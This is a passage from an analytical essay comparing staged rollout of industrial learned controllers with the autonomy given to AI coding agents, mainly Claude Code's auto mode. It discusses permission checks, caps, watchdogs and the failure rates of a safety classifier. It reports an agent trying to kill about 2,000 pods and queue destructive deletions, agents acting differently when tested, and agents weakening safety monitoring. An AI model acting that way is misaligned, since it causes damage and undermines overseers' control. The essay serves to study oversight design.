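More experienced users also give Claude Code more autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it). Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Interruptions may also have risen because an agent running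 without approvals goes wrong more often. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Refinery operators often narrow a controller's limits, while many Claude Code users remove the agent's limits. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The difference is probably because each permission request takes a developer's time and a bad edit is usually easy to undo, while an operator may have to answer for a process upset. In both cases, users set the system's authority to suit their own convenience, and few of them are likely to have tested it first.

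### The parts of a rollout and their equivalents

| Part of a plant rollout | Equivalent for an agent | Examples in use |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The agent works on real tasks, but nobody uses the results | Anthropic ran auto mode's check on 10,000 actions from its staff's sessions; it blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones |
| Approved moves | A person approves each action or plan | Claude Code's former default; the first stage of the Utah pilots |
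| Clamp | A list of permitted tools, folders or treatments | Claude Code; Nolla's preapproved treatments |
| Move limit | A cap on deletions, messages or patients over a given period | Patient counts in the Utah pilots; Anthropic describes no such cap for auto mode |
| Watchdog | A count of blocked actions | Claude Code returns to manual approval after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| Return to prior control | Someone undoes the agent's changes and takes over the task | Version control for code; clinicians in the Legion pilot |
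| Re-entry after an update | A new model starts again with tighter limits | Utah requires signed approval to amend a pilot's proposal; Anthropic describes no such step for auto mode |

Anthropic's shadow run tested the check rather than the agent. A shadow run of the agent itself would often end after one step, because a coding agent needs the output of its first command to choose the second. The example column, by contrast, produces a new temperature every 5 minutes whatever the learned controller recommends. Developers can instead let the agent run its commands in a copy of the project. The copy can be nearly exact, unlike a simulated column, so tests before release can show more about a coding agent than about a plant controller. But developers can't use a copy to learn how customers would react to an agent's emails.

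Caps on the number of actions an agent can take deserve wider use. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes in about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors during training jobs. Auto mode blocked the commands. A cap of ten deletions an hour would also have prevented most of the damage, and enforcing it would have required no judgment about what the user wanted.

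In a plant, a watchdog guards against a crashed learned controller leaving its last setpoint in force. A crashed agent usually stops working, so the greater danger is an agent that keeps trying to get past a block. If no user is present to take over, Claude Code ends the process after too many blocks. Stopping is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it unusable.

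Anthropic also introduced auto mode in steps. Its own staff use it by default, and other users could choose it before it became the default for individual and team plans, with large organizations to follow. Each step gave more people the same level of autonomy, whereas a plant gradually gives one controller more authority over one process. Anthropic's method collects data quickly, but a customer's project may have conditions that earlier users didn't encounter.

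### Where the comparison breaks down

A steam-flow setpoint is one number with a physical range, so two lines of arithmetic can limit it, but an agent's command has no such range. Uploading code can be routine or a serious leak, depending on who can read it at the destination. Auto mode's check therefore has to interpret each action, and it can be wrong. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had wanted, it missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

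This weakens the argument for starting closed-loop control with little operating evidence, because that argument relies on a clamp to limit the damage. Auto mode has "hard denies", such as a ban on sending secrets outside the organization. These resemble interlocks, but the check must recognize an action before it can deny it. Limits that don't depend on interpretation are stronger. For example, an agent without network access cannot send an email, and one with a read-only account cannot delete a customer's records.

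There is also less time to undo an agent's actions. An operator can often reverse a steam move before it has its full effect, but nobody can recall a message that a customer has read. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, though its own model classified the actions, often without information about what happened to the result. At that rate, about four of every 500 actions would be irreversible. A user who has to approve only those four has time to examine them, provided the software can identify them in advance. Claude Code already applies part of this idea by letting the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because users can review those edits through version control.

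With a general AI agent, there may be no earlier method of control to return to. If an agent has written most of a program, there may be no one who knows the code well enough to take over quickly. Without a baseline, it is also harder to decide what error rate is acceptable. Nolla, for example, presents its service as a way to reach people who would otherwise go without care. For them, care with a higher error rate than a dermatologist's might still be better than none.

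Past performance is also weaker evidence for a general agent, because its next task may not resemble its last, whereas future acne prescriptions will probably resemble past ones. Five hundred website edits without errors provide little evidence about how the agent will handle its first change to a payroll database.

An agent may also behave differently when it detects it is being tested, so a clean test record may not predict how it behaves in real work. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent's limits should therefore be enforced by software the agent has no permission to change, just as a learned controller's limiter belongs in the plant's own control system.

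### Whether to use the process-industry model

The best argument for staged rollout is that an agent's authority should grow with evidence, judged against criteria set in advance. The Claude Code data suggest that otherwise people tire of approving requests and drop the checks, whether or not the agent has become more reliable. Plants have long used alternatives to constant approval, such as independent limits and rehearsed fallbacks. Developers can gather some evidence much faster than a plant can, because they can run many copies of an agent at once and repeat a test thousands of times.

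However, much of the model's safety in a plant comes from the plant itself, and an office computer has few of the same protections. A staged rollout could therefore make an agent seem safer than its record supports, especially if the next task is of a new kind or the developer has replaced the model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

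These objections are convincing if a general agent has a single level of authority for everything it does, but much weaker if an organization sets the level separately for each kind of action. It might let an agent edit files under version control without approval, require approval for every message to a customer, and give it no access to backups. After 300 approved messages without an error, which makes an error rate above about 1 percent unlikely, the organization could let the agent send routine replies without approval and have someone review them the same day. If the model were replaced, the organization would require approval for every message again until the new model met the same standard.
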